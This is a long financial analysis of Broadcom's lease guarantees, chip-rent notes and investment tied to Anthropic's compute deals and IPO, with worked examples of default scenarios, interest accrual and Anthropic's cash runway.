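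In October, lenders had committed only part of the $63 billion. The companies called Blackstone the sole provider of the "committed portion" of the junior debt. If that portion is $9 billion, around $10 billion still needed buyers. Wallstreetcn reported that the junior debt would come after Anthropic's IPO, which suggests buyers wanted to see the listing succeed first.

### What Broadcom would pay after a default

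Broadcom's promise in North Star is called residual value support. Broadcom and the lenders said in their joint announcement that it equals the senior debt in size. According to 董, Bloomberg found in a Broadcom regulatory filing that if Anthropic defaults, Broadcom pays the difference between 72.5% of the outstanding lease amount and whatever the racks fetch. Broadcom made a regulatory filing on 27 October, and AiSeek's *Broadcom filing follows a $63 billion financing plan for Anthropic AI capacity* (2026) noted that it used the heading for direct financial obligations and certain off-balance-sheet arrangements.

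The formula also fits the reported amounts. If the lease amount starts at $60 billion, 72.5% of it is $43.5 billion, exactly the amount of senior debt Reuters reported. The other $3 billion of the deal might pay for fees, or for interest due before Anthropic's rent begins.

Suppose Anthropic defaults with $100 outstanding, of which $72.50 is senior debt and $27.50 is junior. If the racks sell for $40, Broadcom pays $32.50. If they sell for $80, it pays nothing.

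| Racks sell for | Broadcom pays | Senior lenders receive | Junior lenders receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $0 | $72.50 | $27.50 |
| $80 | $0 | $72.50 | $7.50 |
| $60 | $12.50 | $72.50 | $0 |
| $40 | $32.50 | $72.50 | $0 |
| $10 | $62.50 | $72.50 | $0 |

The senior lenders get the same amount in every row, so Broadcom and the junior lenders bear the risk of low prices for used chips. With the full $60 billion outstanding, a sale at 40% would cost Broadcom $19.5 billion, almost two quarters of operating cash flow at the spring quarter's rate.

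A default on the first day is an extreme case, though. Rent reduces the amount outstanding, and Broadcom's exposure falls with it. Broadcom's loss in a later default depends on how quickly the racks lose value relative to Anthropic's payments. If the racks cost $100 and rent reduces the amount outstanding by $20 a year, $60 remains after two years, and Broadcom guarantees $43.50 of it. If Anthropic then defaults and the racks have lost 40% of their value each year, they sell for $36 and Broadcom pays $7.50. If they have lost half each year, they sell for $25 and Broadcom pays $18.50. At North Star's size, those payments would be $4.5 billion and $11.1 billion. Broadcom could absorb either, but the second is more than the cash its operations generate in a quarter at the spring rate.

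Broadcom considers any payment unlikely, 董 reported. That view has some basis, because Broadcom pays only if Anthropic defaults and the racks sell for less than 72.5% of what Anthropic still owes. Broadcom owes nothing if used TPUs become almost worthless but Anthropic keeps paying rent, or if Anthropic fails while used TPUs are scarce and expensive.

### Why chip prices and Anthropic's credit could fall together

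A default by Anthropic and low resale prices for the chips share a likely cause. Anthropic would struggle to pay its rent if demand for AI grew much more slowly than it expects, or if competition pushed prices down. Other AI companies would then be cutting their own orders, and few would want used accelerators. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of default is 10% and the chance of low resale prices is 30%. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be 3%. In the worst case, low resale prices are almost certain once Anthropic has defaulted, and the chance of both is close to 10%.

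TPUs make this problem worse, because few companies could use a gigawatt of them. Google could, and so could an AI company that already runs its models on TPUs, but most potential buyers have written their software for Nvidia's chips. A default would also put a large amount of similar equipment on the market at once, since Big Sky and North Star together cover about 2.5 gigawatts.

Broadcom itself helps to make the racks obsolete, because each new generation of TPU does more work for the same electricity, which lowers the price anyone will pay for the previous one. If Broadcom finds another customer for the old racks, that customer may buy fewer new ones, so a default could hurt Broadcom's sales in the same quarter that it has to pay the lenders.

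Anthropic could also fail in a milder way, by losing customers to a rival while total demand for AI keeps growing. The rival would need more computing power, and if it were Google, it could run its models on Anthropic's racks with little trouble. Resale prices might then hold up well enough for Broadcom to owe nothing. A shortage of chips or electricity would also support resale prices, since working racks in a building with power are worth more when new ones take a year to arrive.

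Broadcom mostly answers the risk by pointing to demand. Tan told analysts in September that Broadcom was considering "residual value guarantees" for the two leading labs and that it "makes economic sense for Broadcom to invest in and enable these guys", SiliconANGLE reported. In the North Star announcement, he said the need for AI computing was growing at an extraordinary pace. That is a good argument for making the sales but a weaker defense of the guarantee, which costs Broadcom money only if demand disappoints. The option to take over a lease is a better defense, at least in Big Sky, because it would spare Broadcom from having to sell the racks when demand is weak.

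The lenders have more protection. The senior lenders have Broadcom's guarantee and are repaid in installments, and Blackstone gets its high return. In Broadcom's announcement, Blackstone's president, Jon Gray, also pointed to fast-growing demand. But the senior lenders' protection is only as good as Broadcom's credit. The rating agency Moody's called Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies but warned that the risk would rise if it did several such deals in a short time, KSL reported. Big Sky and North Star came less than five months apart. Their maximum guarantees total more than $72 billion, although the two should not peak together, since Anthropic will be paying down the first lease while the second is still growing.

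### How the banks nearly withdrew

North Star almost failed in its last weeks. Interest rates were rising, and the banks thought lending to AI companies had become riskier. Some considered pulling out because they didn't think the pay justified the risk, according to the Wall Street Journal. Tan spent the final weekend before the announcement negotiating with bank executives himself. The banks stayed after he agreed to a higher interest rate on the loans and a stronger promise to protect them from losses.

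Anthropic presumably pays for the higher rate through higher rent. Broadcom made the stronger promise, so it took on more risk to rescue its customer's financing. Tan said in the announcement that the deal "validates that there is capital available" for AI computing. That seems generous, since the capital became available only after Broadcom improved the terms in the weekend's bargaining.

Bloomberg reported that the banks planned to sell roughly half of their senior debt exposure, about $21 billion, as bonds to investors in the US market for highly rated corporate debt. The sale could come as early as the first quarter of 2027, after the first chips arrive. The bonds would run for about five years and repay principal in installments. The banks could still change the size and timing of the sale to suit the market.

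Until then the banks carry the risk that interest rates rise. They have agreed to a ceiling on the loan rate, so if investors want more than that in 2027, the banks will have to sell the bonds at a discount. On a five-year bond repaid in installments, each percentage point above the ceiling takes roughly 2.5% off the price, or about $500 million on $21 billion. Some banks might keep the loans to avoid that loss, but they would then have less room to lend for Broadcom's next deal.

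### How much more AI debt lenders will take

By October, AI-related financing worldwide had passed $455 billion for the year, according to Bloomberg figures, and asset managers were becoming less willing to take on more. Some banks had sold AI loans at a discount to free up capital, while others kept theirs. Morgan Stanley, one of the North Star banks, was struggling to sell about $300 million of bonds for a Kansas City data center run by Lambda, an AI computing startup. It had roughly doubled the yield and still found few buyers.

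North Star's bonds should be easier to sell, since Broadcom is a much stronger company than Lambda. Big Sky is the closer comparison, but accounts of its debt sale conflict. The Journal reported that Apollo still hadn't placed some of the debt with investors more than four months after the deal. An Apollo spokesperson said the firm had placed all of it.

Other chip companies are seeking money from the same investors. In August, Nvidia announced partnerships with six financial institutions, including Blackstone, to raise more than $500 billion for AI projects and help customers buy its chips, according to 杨's *四大华尔街巨头630亿美元豪掷Anthropic算力，博通为芯片残值托底*. Guarantees like Broadcom's have also become common enough that bond traders track them. TNW reported that Bloomberg put the total from AI companies at about $70 billion in mid-August. North Star alone has since added more than $40 billion.

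To meet its forecasts, Broadcom will need far more financing from these lenders. Big Sky and North Star pay for about 2.5 of the 20 gigawatts that the June platform is supposed to finance by the end of 2028. At the same price per gigawatt, the remaining 17.5 would cost $600 billion to $700 billion, more than all the AI-related financing that Bloomberg counted worldwide in the first ten months of 2026. If lenders required Broadcom to guarantee the same share as in North Star, its guarantees would total more than $400 billion over the life of the program. The amount at risk at any one time would be lower, because earlier leases would be partly repaid as new ones began.

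## Broadcom's $42 billion loan to Anthropic

Broadcom has also agreed to lend to Anthropic. Under a Note Purchase Agreement that took effect on 31 March 2026, Anthropic can pay up to $42 billion of its chip rent with notes (promises to pay later) instead of cash. Anthropic published the agreement in October as Exhibit 4.4 to its prospectus, and *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) sets out its main terms.

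### How a note replaces rent

An Anthropic subsidiary leases equipment from Broadcom and owes a fee every quarter. The subsidiary can pay in cash, or Anthropic can issue Broadcom a note for the amount, in which case Broadcom is lending Anthropic the fee by letting it pay later. Broadcom never hands over any money under the agreement, so Anthropic can't use the loan to pay for salaries, electricity or another company's chips.

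KSL reported that the notes could cover about a third of the $125.2 billion Anthropic expects to pay over a five-year lease. Spread evenly, those payments come to about $6.3 billion a quarter. If Anthropic paid entirely in notes, it would reach the $42 billion limit in less than seven quarters.

The loan may never reach $42 billion, because Broadcom can pass leases to special-purpose vehicles, as it did in the Big Sky deal when it arranged for an investor partner to take over the lease. The notes cover only fees that Anthropic owes to Broadcom, and a vehicle's lenders need cash. Each lease passed to a vehicle therefore reduces the rent that notes can cover, unless Broadcom pays the vehicle on Anthropic's behalf and takes a note in return.

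### Interest that adds to the debt

A note carries 9% annual interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues it during a "Breach Period", presumably a time when Anthropic has broken some term of its contracts. Anthropic capitalizes the interest, adding it to the amount owed every quarter instead of paying it in cash.

At 9% a year, interest adds 2.25% each quarter. A $10 billion note grows to $10.225 billion after three months, and the next quarter's interest is 2.25% of that larger sum. After *n* quarters, Anthropic owes $10 billion × 1.0225ⁿ, or $10 billion × 1.0325ⁿ at the higher rate.

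| Time since Anthropic issued a $10 billion note | Owed at 9% | Owed at 13% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $10.9 billion | $11.4 billion |
| 2 years | $11.9 billion | $12.9 billion |
| 3 years | $13.1 billion | $14.7 billion |
| 5 years | $15.6 billion | $19.0 billion |

If Anthropic issued the full $42 billion in notes at 9% and repaid nothing for three years, it would owe about $55 billion. The debt on the notes would grow as the equipment aged, whereas Anthropic's rent pays down the vehicles' debt while the racks lose value.

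Broadcom's 9% interest rate falls between the rates for junior investors in the Big Sky and North Star deals, so it is not a favor to Anthropic. Epoch AI found that in Big Sky, one group of investors with Broadcom's guarantee earns 5.75%, while the junior investors, who have no guarantee, earn 8.5%. In North Star, Blackstone was reportedly offered more than 10% on the junior debt. The junior rates are the better comparison because Broadcom has no guarantor for the notes either. However, a supplier can also build a discount or a markup into the rent, and readers can't check for one because Anthropic blacked out the prices per pod (a large group of linked TPUs) in the contracts it published.

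### Conversion, default and the effect of the listing

Anthropic said in its prospectus that it did not expect to sell any notes before completing its IPO, according to KSL. If that proved right, Anthropic owed Broadcom nothing under the agreement when it listed, and had no notes to repay or convert. The $42 billion is a limit on future borrowing, so it doesn't belong in a total of Anthropic's existing debts.

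The notes can convert into Anthropic shares, and that feature's value depends on the conversion price. If Broadcom held a $1 billion note and could choose to convert it at $50 a share, it would receive 20 million shares, worth $1.66 billion at the $83 offer price. If the conversion price followed the market, Broadcom would receive shares worth about $1 billion, and the main benefit would be exchanging the debt for shares it could sell. Rijo noted that Anthropic withheld several conversion prices from its published financing agreements. At a conversion price of $83, the full $42 billion would convert into about 506 million shares, a little under 3% of the company.

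Some of Anthropic's other notes show how much such a feature can be worth. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributed the company's reported loss of about $80 billion to notes whose value had risen with its share price. The loss reflected the increased value of the note holders' claims rather than money Anthropic had spent.

Broadcom has some protection if Anthropic gets into trouble. In April 2026 Anthropic put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit, and it may have to add more. Anthropic also warned that certain payment or performance defaults could make much of its rent due at once while limiting its ability to pay that rent with notes. The restriction on notes would limit how much Broadcom could lose on them, but Anthropic would find the loan hardest to use when it needed it most, because one missed payment could leave it with a far larger bill. The 13%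 rate suggests that Anthropic could still issue notes after milder breaches.

### What the loan means for Broadcom

The loan lets Broadcom supply equipment that Anthropic can't or doesn't want to pay for yet. Under US accounting rules, a supplier that leases out equipment for most of its useful life generally records a sale at the start, as long as it expects to collect the rent. With a shorter lease, it records the rent as revenue over time. Either way, Broadcom could report revenue from Anthropic while receiving only a promissory note in return.

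Broadcom would still have to pay its own suppliers in cash. On 3 May 2026 it had $128.1 billion of binding purchase commitments, mainly for inventory. About $55 billion of that falls in fiscal 2027 and $73 billion in fiscal 2028, the years in which Anthropic is due to take most of its TPUs. The commitments cover purchases for all of Broadcom's customers, but whenever Anthropic pays with a note, Broadcom has to find the cash for silicon and memory elsewhere.

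Broadcom could probably afford the loan. Broadcom (2026) reported free cash flow, the cash left after running the business and investing in equipment, of $13.7 billion for the quarter that ended on 2 August. At that rate, it would take about nine months to generate $42 billion. The loan would still be large, at more than 60% of the $66.7 billion that Broadcom itself owed bondholders and banks in May.

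In return, Broadcom would earn 9% interest, or about $3.8 billion in the first year on a full $42 billion, though it would receive none of that in cash that year. Broadcom sold five-year bonds in January 2026 that pay 4.3%. If it could fund the whole loan at that rate, it would keep a margin of 4.7 percentage points, or about $2 billion a year.

That margin has to compensate Broadcom for the risk of default. If Broadcom recovered 40 cents on the dollar after a default, a margin of 4.7 points would cover its expected losses as long as the chance of default stayed below about 8% a year. The loan is riskier than this calculation suggests, because a default would probably also bring claims under Broadcom's guarantees to outside lenders. The notes would raise Broadcom's maximum exposure from more than $72 billion to almost $115 billion, although it is unlikely to face all of that at once.

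Broadcom may be able to pass on some of the risk. It can designate a financing partner, which presumably means another investor could buy the notes and Broadcom would get its cash. It already does something similar with ordinary customer invoices, selling $2.35 billion of them in the six months to 3 May to financial institutions, which can't demand the money back if a customer fails to pay. Finding a buyer for tens of billions of dollars of Anthropic notes on the same terms would be much harder.

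Lending also complicates Broadcom's relationship with Anthropic. In its prospectus, Anthropic disclosed "potential conflicts of interest" and warned that Broadcom's decisions on pricing and hardware could affect Anthropic's ability to get enough computing power. Broadcom gains as a supplier when Anthropic orders more racks, but as a creditor it might prefer that Anthropic save its money and repay the notes. And if Anthropic wanted to move work to Amazon's chips, it would be negotiating with Broadcom while possibly owing it billions.

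### Broadcom's stake in Anthropic

Anthropic has not disclosed how many shares Broadcom bought in November's private sale. If the seven buyers split the shares equally, Broadcom bought about 45 million for $3.7 billion, or roughly a quarter of one percent of the company. The actual number could be much higher or lower.

The evidence for an earlier stake is weak. CEOInterviews' *Hock Tan on Anthropic investment* quotes Tan telling a Bloomberg conference, "We went in on that leap of faith". The website labeled the remark as about an investment, but Tan could just as well have meant Broadcom's decision to take on a young company as a major customer. In its list of each company's roles in the Big Sky deal, capefearadvisors noted that Google held a stake in Anthropic but described Broadcom only as the chips' designer and the debt's guarantor.

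Broadcom's shares in Anthropic probably carry no votes. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a non-voting class, Class N, held mainly by "strategic business partners". These shares have the same economic rights as the shares sold to the public and generally convert into voting shares when the holder sells them to an unrelated buyer. If Broadcom holds Class N, it gains or loses with Anthropic's share price but has no vote on where Anthropic buys its chips.

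### The argument over circular financing

Circular financing is an arrangement in which a supplier lends to, guarantees or invests in its own customer. Broadcom now does all three for Anthropic. 董 reported that critics call North Star circular financing.

Critics mainly worry that such sales can make demand look stronger than it is. A customer may order more when it can pay with a note than when it needs cash. The supplier reports the extra revenue, its shares rise, and lenders see a growing market and offer more money. All of this can happen before any end user has paid for anything. If too few end users arrive, the supplier loses both its future orders and the money it lent.

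Others stress how few companies the financing depends on. "It feels that there's quite a concentrated bet right now on two companies," Robert Leitao of the investment bank Rothschild & Co told Reuters, referring to whether the two could earn enough to support the financing. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, said that Nvidia was using its balance sheet on a massive scale and that Broadcom was "having to follow suit". Campbell and Pau, writing about Big Sky in The Information, thought this was a bigger gamble for Broadcom than for Nvidia, because Broadcom has less money to fall back on.

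Defenders of the loan can reply that suppliers have long financed their customers. Carmakers lend to car buyers, and makers of tractors and aircraft help customers pay for expensive machines that earn money over many years. A five-year lease on a TPU rack fits that pattern. But the practice has also gone badly in the technology industry. Around 2000, the telephone equipment maker Lucent lent heavily to young network operators, including Winstar, which went bankrupt in 2001. Repayment of those loans depended on whether the borrowers could eventually earn enough from their own customers.

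Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter. Mowshowitz put its cash flow for the first half of the year at $3.9 billion. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* that computing took 58% of third-quarter revenue. That is about $9.7 billion, which left roughly $7 billion for everything else. If Anthropic had issued no notes, as it expected, Broadcom's loan contributed nothing to these results.

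The full $42 billion of notes and an equal share of the private sale would together provide less than $46 billion, enough to cover only about 37% of the $125.2 billion in lease payments. Anthropic would have to find the rest elsewhere. Some of its other funding from suppliers also depends on its sales. Rijo reported that Google can tie $30 billion to revenue targets.

These facts rebut the claim that suppliers' money created an illusion of demand for Claude, but they are much less useful for predicting whether demand will be large enough in 2028. Anthropic earned its third-quarter revenue with only a small part of the hardware that Tan expects it to deploy by then. Computing costs were also rising as a share of revenue, and Mowshowitz noted that growth had slowed, though 45% in three months is extraordinary for a company of this size.

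Anthropic's quarterly reports should be the most direct test. Mowshowitz put its cash at $131 billion before the IPO, so it had little reason to borrow at 9%. If it keeps paying rent in cash while the leases grow, the loan will look like insurance it never needed. The critics will have a much stronger case if Anthropic issues notes quarter after quarter, especially if any carry the 13% rate.

Computing costs matter for the same reason. If they fell as a share of revenue while cash flow was positive, customers would be covering the cost of the new racks, but if the share kept rising, Anthropic would increasingly depend on investors and suppliers.

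If Anthropic paid with notes, Broadcom would record revenue before receiving the cash. Free cash flow was 46% of revenue in the quarter to August, and that share would fall if Anthropic used notes on a large scale. But it could stay high while the vehicles were buying the racks, since their lenders' cash reaches Broadcom whether or not revenue from Claude's users ever covers the rent. A better test would be whether an outside investor bought the notes without a guarantee from Broadcom, since that investor would be relying on Anthropic's ability to pay and would have no chips to sell.

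## What the money from the listing changes for Broadcom

Anthropic raised about $117 billion after fees from its listing and the accompanying private sale, adding to the about $131 billion it already had. The payments it has contracted to make before 2031 are nearly twice that combined total, so Anthropic still depends on its revenue. The new money matters most to Broadcom if that revenue is lower than expected.

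### Anthropic's revenue, losses and cash

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, 47% more than in the second quarter and twelve times as much as a year earlier. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, took these figures from the amended prospectus Anthropic filed on 2 November. Much of the growth came from existing customers, who were spending about nine times as much as a year before. But quarterly growth had slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third.

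Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It blamed the loss on a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations and $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under multi-year contracts. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated in *Anthropic, Amended* that computing cost 58 cents for each dollar of revenue in the third quarter, up from 48 cents in the second.

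Anthropic intends to replace the expensive short-term capacity with chips that it leases and installs in dedicated data centers. Broadcom's leases work this way, so each new rack could add to Anthropic's rent but lower its average cost of computing.

The net loss looks far worse than the operating loss. It came to $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but $94.3 billion of that reflected the rising value of convertible notes and other liabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic closes US$ 93.5 billion IPO and shares fall 8.5%* (2026). The operating loss was only $1.26 billion, and operations generated $6.6 billion of cash. (These figures leave about $8 billion of the net loss unexplained.)

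Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and cash equivalents on 30 June, according to EconoTimes' *FT* (2026). Mowshowitz's figure of $131 billion presumably includes short-term investments. Anthropic also has a five-year, $15 billion credit line from banks led by Morgan Stanley, one of the borrowing options described in *Anthropic能拿下“股市最大IPO”，却未必能有“债市投资级* (董, 2026). Anthropic's only debt at the end of June was $6.2 billion of convertible notes owed to Amazon.

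### How much of the money was new

The $81.3 billion in most headlines is the gross value of the original public offering alone. An earlier estimate put Anthropic's net proceeds at about $84.6 billion. That estimate most likely included the $26 billion private sale but assumed a smaller public offering at a lower price.

The arithmetic supports this explanation. At $74, the midpoint of the original price range, the 825 million shares first on offer would have raised $61.1 billion. Subtracting fees and the proceeds going to existing shareholders, then adding the private sale, gives just under $85 billion. The higher final price and larger number of shares added about $20 billion, and the underwriters' extra shares added another $12.2 billion, bringing the total to the $117 billion that Anthropic expected to keep.

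Anthropic's final prospectus divided the private sale by buyer, though its closing announcement did not. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) lists $10 billion each from Google and Nvidia, $2.5 billion from AMD, $1 billion each from Broadcom, Micron and Microsoft, and $500 million from TSMC's investment arm. Broadcom therefore spent much less than the $3.7 billion of an equal split. It received about 12 million shares, less than a tenth of one percent of the company. It supplied under 1% of the money Anthropic raised, so Broadcom's investment can hardly be paying Anthropic's rent to Broadcom.

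Some of the partners' money was not new. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, explained that the Google and AMD purchases replaced $12.5 billion that the two companies had already agreed to provide under certain conditions. Anthropic now has that cash unconditionally, but it can draw $12.5 billion less later. Cape Fear Advisors suspected that Nvidia's purchase fulfilled its 2025 agreement to invest up to $10 billion. If so, only $3.5 billion of the private sale was new money.

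| Source of money after the listing | Amount | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Cash and investments from before the listing | about $131 billion | None |
| Listing and private sale, after fees | about $117 billion | None |
| Bank credit line | $15 billion | Secured until two major agencies rate Anthropic investment grade |
| Broadcom's notes | up to $42 billion | Only for chip rent |
| Amazon | up to $15 billion | Computing capacity must reach agreed milestones |
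| Google | up to $10 billion | Revenue targets and terms in other computing agreements |
| AMD | up to $2.5 billion | AMD must deliver its chips and Anthropic must deploy them |

The first two rows add up to about $248 billion, provided Anthropic did not run down its cash between June and November.

### The $900.9 billion of spending commitments

In the amendment it filed on 10 November, Anthropic reported $900.9 billion of purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. It expects to pay $70.7 billion in the 12 months after 30 September 2026 and $451.6 billion in total before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Almost all of the other $449 billion falls between 2031 and 2045.

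The total seemed to jump between October and November, mainly because Anthropic had left it blank in the October filing. Estimates based on the individual contracts ranged from $567 billion to about $800 billion. On 2 November, Anthropic gave a total of $895.4 billion, which also included agreements signed after the end of September.

Some commitments grew. The minimum for Google's cloud service rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion within a week. The total had risen by another $5.5 billion by 10 November. Microsoft may account for part of that increase, since its minimum rose from $44.9 billion in October to $47.2 billion in the final prospectus.

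*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) sets out the terms for the largest suppliers. The technology analyst Nick Patience described the problems with two smaller ones, Lambda and Nscale.

| Supplier | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | about $125.2 billion | Rent over five years |
| Google Cloud | about $121.3 billion | Minimum spending into 2033 |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029, but either side can give 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
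| Amazon | $110.0 billion | Minimum spending until April 2036 |
| Microsoft | at least $47.2 billion | Minimum spending until June 2033 |
| Nscale | up to $44.6 billion | Nscale still has to find financing |
| Lambda | $34.9 billion | Anthropic may cancel because Lambda missed a lease deadline |

These seven add up to about $600 billion, or two thirds of the total. Anthropic has to pay the Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimums even if it uses less capacity, and can end those agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches them. But Cape Fear Advisors noted that $213.8 billion of all the commitments either depended on conditions, such as a supplier's financing, or came with termination rights. Anthropic expected to pay only $4.3 billion of that $213.8 billion in the first 12 months, so it has little room to reduce its bills before the autumn of 2027.

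### How long the cash would last

The $451.6 billion averages almost $8.9 billion a month over 51 months. At that rate, the $117 billion would last about 13 months without any revenue, or 28 months with the cash from before the listing added.

The bills start lower and rise, so the money would last somewhat longer. After paying the first year's $70.7 billion, Anthropic would have $46 billion of the listing money left. That would cover nearly five more months at the average rate for the rest of the period, until about February 2028.

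Anthropic has revenue, but it matters more how much of that revenue it could do without. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that revenue over the four quarters to September 2027 would reach $193.6 billion if it kept growing at the third quarter's pace, but only $81.7 billion if growth kept slowing as sharply as it just had. In the slow case, revenue would level off at about $84 billion a year.

Suppose this happens while Anthropic signs no new contracts and its other costs stay at about $23 billion a year, their third-quarter rate without the donation charge. Revenue would then fall short of costs by about $12 billion in the first year and about $182 billion over the following 39 months. Anthropic would therefore need roughly $194 billion from its reserves by the end of 2030.

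In a bad case, the roughly $131 billion Anthropic had before the listing would have run out in late 2029. With $248 billion, it would reach 2031 with about $54 billion left, but would still have the $449 billion of later commitments to meet. These estimates are rough. If revenue keeps growing at anything like the recent pace, Anthropic could probably have paid Broadcom without the listing.

### Rent in cash and a safer guarantee

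With $248 billion available, Anthropic has little reason to pay its chip rent with Broadcom's 9% notes. In the slow-growth case without a listing, it would have been about $63 billion short by the end of 2030, and Broadcom's $42 billion of notes would have been an obvious way to cover much of that.

The evidence for this benefit is indirect, because Anthropic has not yet published a quarterly report as a listed company. It also didn't expect to issue any notes before the listing, so the listing may only have helped it keep paying in cash.

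The listing also makes Anthropic less likely to default while Broadcom is guaranteeing its leases. If Anthropic repays the five-year Big Sky debt evenly, it will have repaid about 90% of it by the end of 2030. It will have repaid less of the North Star debt, perhaps 70%, because those deliveries start in 2027. In the slow-growth case, the listing money would therefore cover most of the period when Broadcom has a lot to lose.

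Cash is also useful protection because, unlike used TPUs, it keeps its value when demand for AI falls. But Anthropic could spend the cash before then. If it no longer needed the chips, it could also try to renegotiate its leases while it still had money.

### What lenders can now see

Lenders had little information about Anthropic before the listing. In June the Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA) rated Anthropic BB+, one step below investment grade, for about $4.4 billion of junior debt in the Big Sky deal. Wallstreetcn, citing documents obtained by the Financial Times, reported that KBRA received figures for revenue and adjusted operating income, along with a forecast for the second quarter, but no figures for free cash flow. Its analysts had to estimate some of the missing figures and used a risk score instead of a full financial model.

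Anthropic now has to publish quarterly reports and audited annual accounts. The third-quarter figures in the prospectus were unaudited. Lenders can also watch the share price for signs of trouble, and they know that Anthropic's shares, worth over $1 trillion in total, would lose their value before the company failed completely.

Lenders did not automatically become more confident when they had more information. Four days after Anthropic published its prospectus, EconoTimes relayed a Financial Times report that Blackstone, which had previously expected an investment-grade rating, had told investors that a lower rating was possible. Blackstone is well placed to judge because it has committed to junior debt that Broadcom does not guarantee.

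Fund managers still expected Anthropic to receive a BB rating after the listing, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic debt could receive junk rating, Wall Street predicts* (2026). In October, Tony Trzcinka, a portfolio manager at Impax Asset Management, had said he thought Anthropic's balance sheet supported an investment-grade rating at its level of debt at the time, 董 reported. But he expected the agencies to weigh its enormous future payments, its short history and its circular dealings with suppliers.

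Rao (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs* that both companies' bankers had been pressing for investment-grade ratings. Such a rating for Anthropic could be worth more to Broadcom than the cash from the listing. If senior lenders trusted Anthropic's own credit, Broadcom could offer smaller guarantees on the next deals, or none. The listing has made that easier to imagine, but by late November there was no sign of it.

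### The junior debt that waited for the listing

About half of North Star's $18 billion of junior debt still needed buyers at the end of October, and Wallstreetcn had reported that its sale would wait for the IPO.

This is the most direct evidence that lenders cared about the listing. Selling the remaining debt would also help Broadcom soon, because the vehicle needs the money to buy all of its equipment. At about $40 billion per gigawatt, $9 billion pays for almost a quarter of a gigawatt.

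The listing removed the reported reason for waiting, but investors may still ask for a high return. If they accept less than the 10% or more that Chang reported for Blackstone, the listing has probably improved Anthropic's credit, although a general fall in interest rates could also lower the return they accept.

Later deals will need much more money from investors who have no guarantee. Such investors provide about 30% of North Star's financing, through junior debt and the owners' investment. At the same proportion, the 17.5 gigawatts still to be financed under Broadcom's program would need $180 billion to $210 billion from them. Anthropic would not have to raise all of it, since the program also covers OpenAI.

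### Selling more shares later

Anthropic can now raise money by selling new shares on the stock market, without negotiating a private funding round. It may need to, since it warned in its prospectus that it could seek more financing sooner than expected.

The share price has been high enough for this, though unstable. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) put it above $110 on 1 December, up from roughly $82 a week earlier, around the time the company joined some large stock indexes. To raise $50 billion, Anthropic would need to issue about 455 million shares at $110 or 610 million at $82. Either number is less than 5% of the shares outstanding, so Anthropic could raise the money affordably even at the lower price.

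For Broadcom, the best way for its customer Anthropic to raise money is to sell new shares, because Anthropic never has to repay the cash and Broadcom does not have to guarantee it. But investors are least likely to buy new shares if demand for Claude is falling, which is when Broadcom would most want Anthropic to have the cash.

### Where else the money can go

Anthropic plans to use the proceeds for general corporate purposes, including computing and infrastructure, and has not reserved any for Broadcom. Broadcom's leases account for 14% of all the commitments and at most 28% of those due before 2031. If Anthropic divided the $117 billion among its suppliers in those proportions, between $16 billion and $32 billion would go toward Broadcom's chips. Much of that would go to the lenders that paid for the chips rather than to Broadcom.

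Anthropic also has to pay other suppliers soon. Its contracts with SpaceX alone will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, which Anthropic expected to happen in December 2026. If Anthropic cancels those contracts in 2027 and relies more on leased TPUs, Broadcom will benefit, but only if the TPU racks have buildings and power by then.

Anthropic's income is also less certain than its bills. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, pointed out that the company's customers can leave at any time. For now, though, Anthropic seems to have too little computing capacity. Patience cited a November survey by the research firm Futurum in which 62% of companies using Claude said usage limits had slowed or blocked work in the previous 30 days. Spending the new money on more chips would make sense while the shortage lasts.

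### Other AI companies still have trouble borrowing

Investors who are willing to buy Anthropic shares may not be willing to lend to weaker companies. Lambda and Nscale, two of Anthropic's smaller suppliers, have promised capacity that they still lack a lease or financing for. Bonds from CoreWeave, another company that rents out AI computing, yielded about 15% on the day Anthropic began trading. In October, Morgan Stanley had reportedly struggled to sell just $300 million of bonds for Lambda's Kansas City data center.

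Access to affordable financing affects Broadcom even if Anthropic has plenty of money, because Broadcom's racks need data centers and many of the companies building them have to borrow. In the November amendment, Anthropic added a warning that suppliers without such financing might deliver capacity late, charge more for it or fail to deliver it.

OpenAI, the other company that Broadcom's financing program serves, is in a weaker position. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI's operating loss in the latest quarter was 24 times Anthropic's, although differences in accounting limit the comparison. It also reported that OpenAI had lowered its target valuation to $1.25 trillion. Broadcom's forecasts also depend on orders from OpenAI, which gets none of the money that Anthropic raised.

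## Why Broadcom's shares fell by a third from June

Roughly two thirds of the fall had happened by 5 June, two trading days after Broadcom reported its results and almost five months before Anthropic published its prospectus. The shares kept falling gradually through the summer and autumn, although Broadcom's profits continued to grow.

### What the 33% measures

The shares touched their high of $495 during trading on 3 June, according to Weiss Ratings' *Broadcom Inc. (AVGO) Down 4.6%*, and Broadcom reported its results that evening. On 26 October, the day before Luria's upgrade, the shares closed at $329.17, 33.5% below that high.

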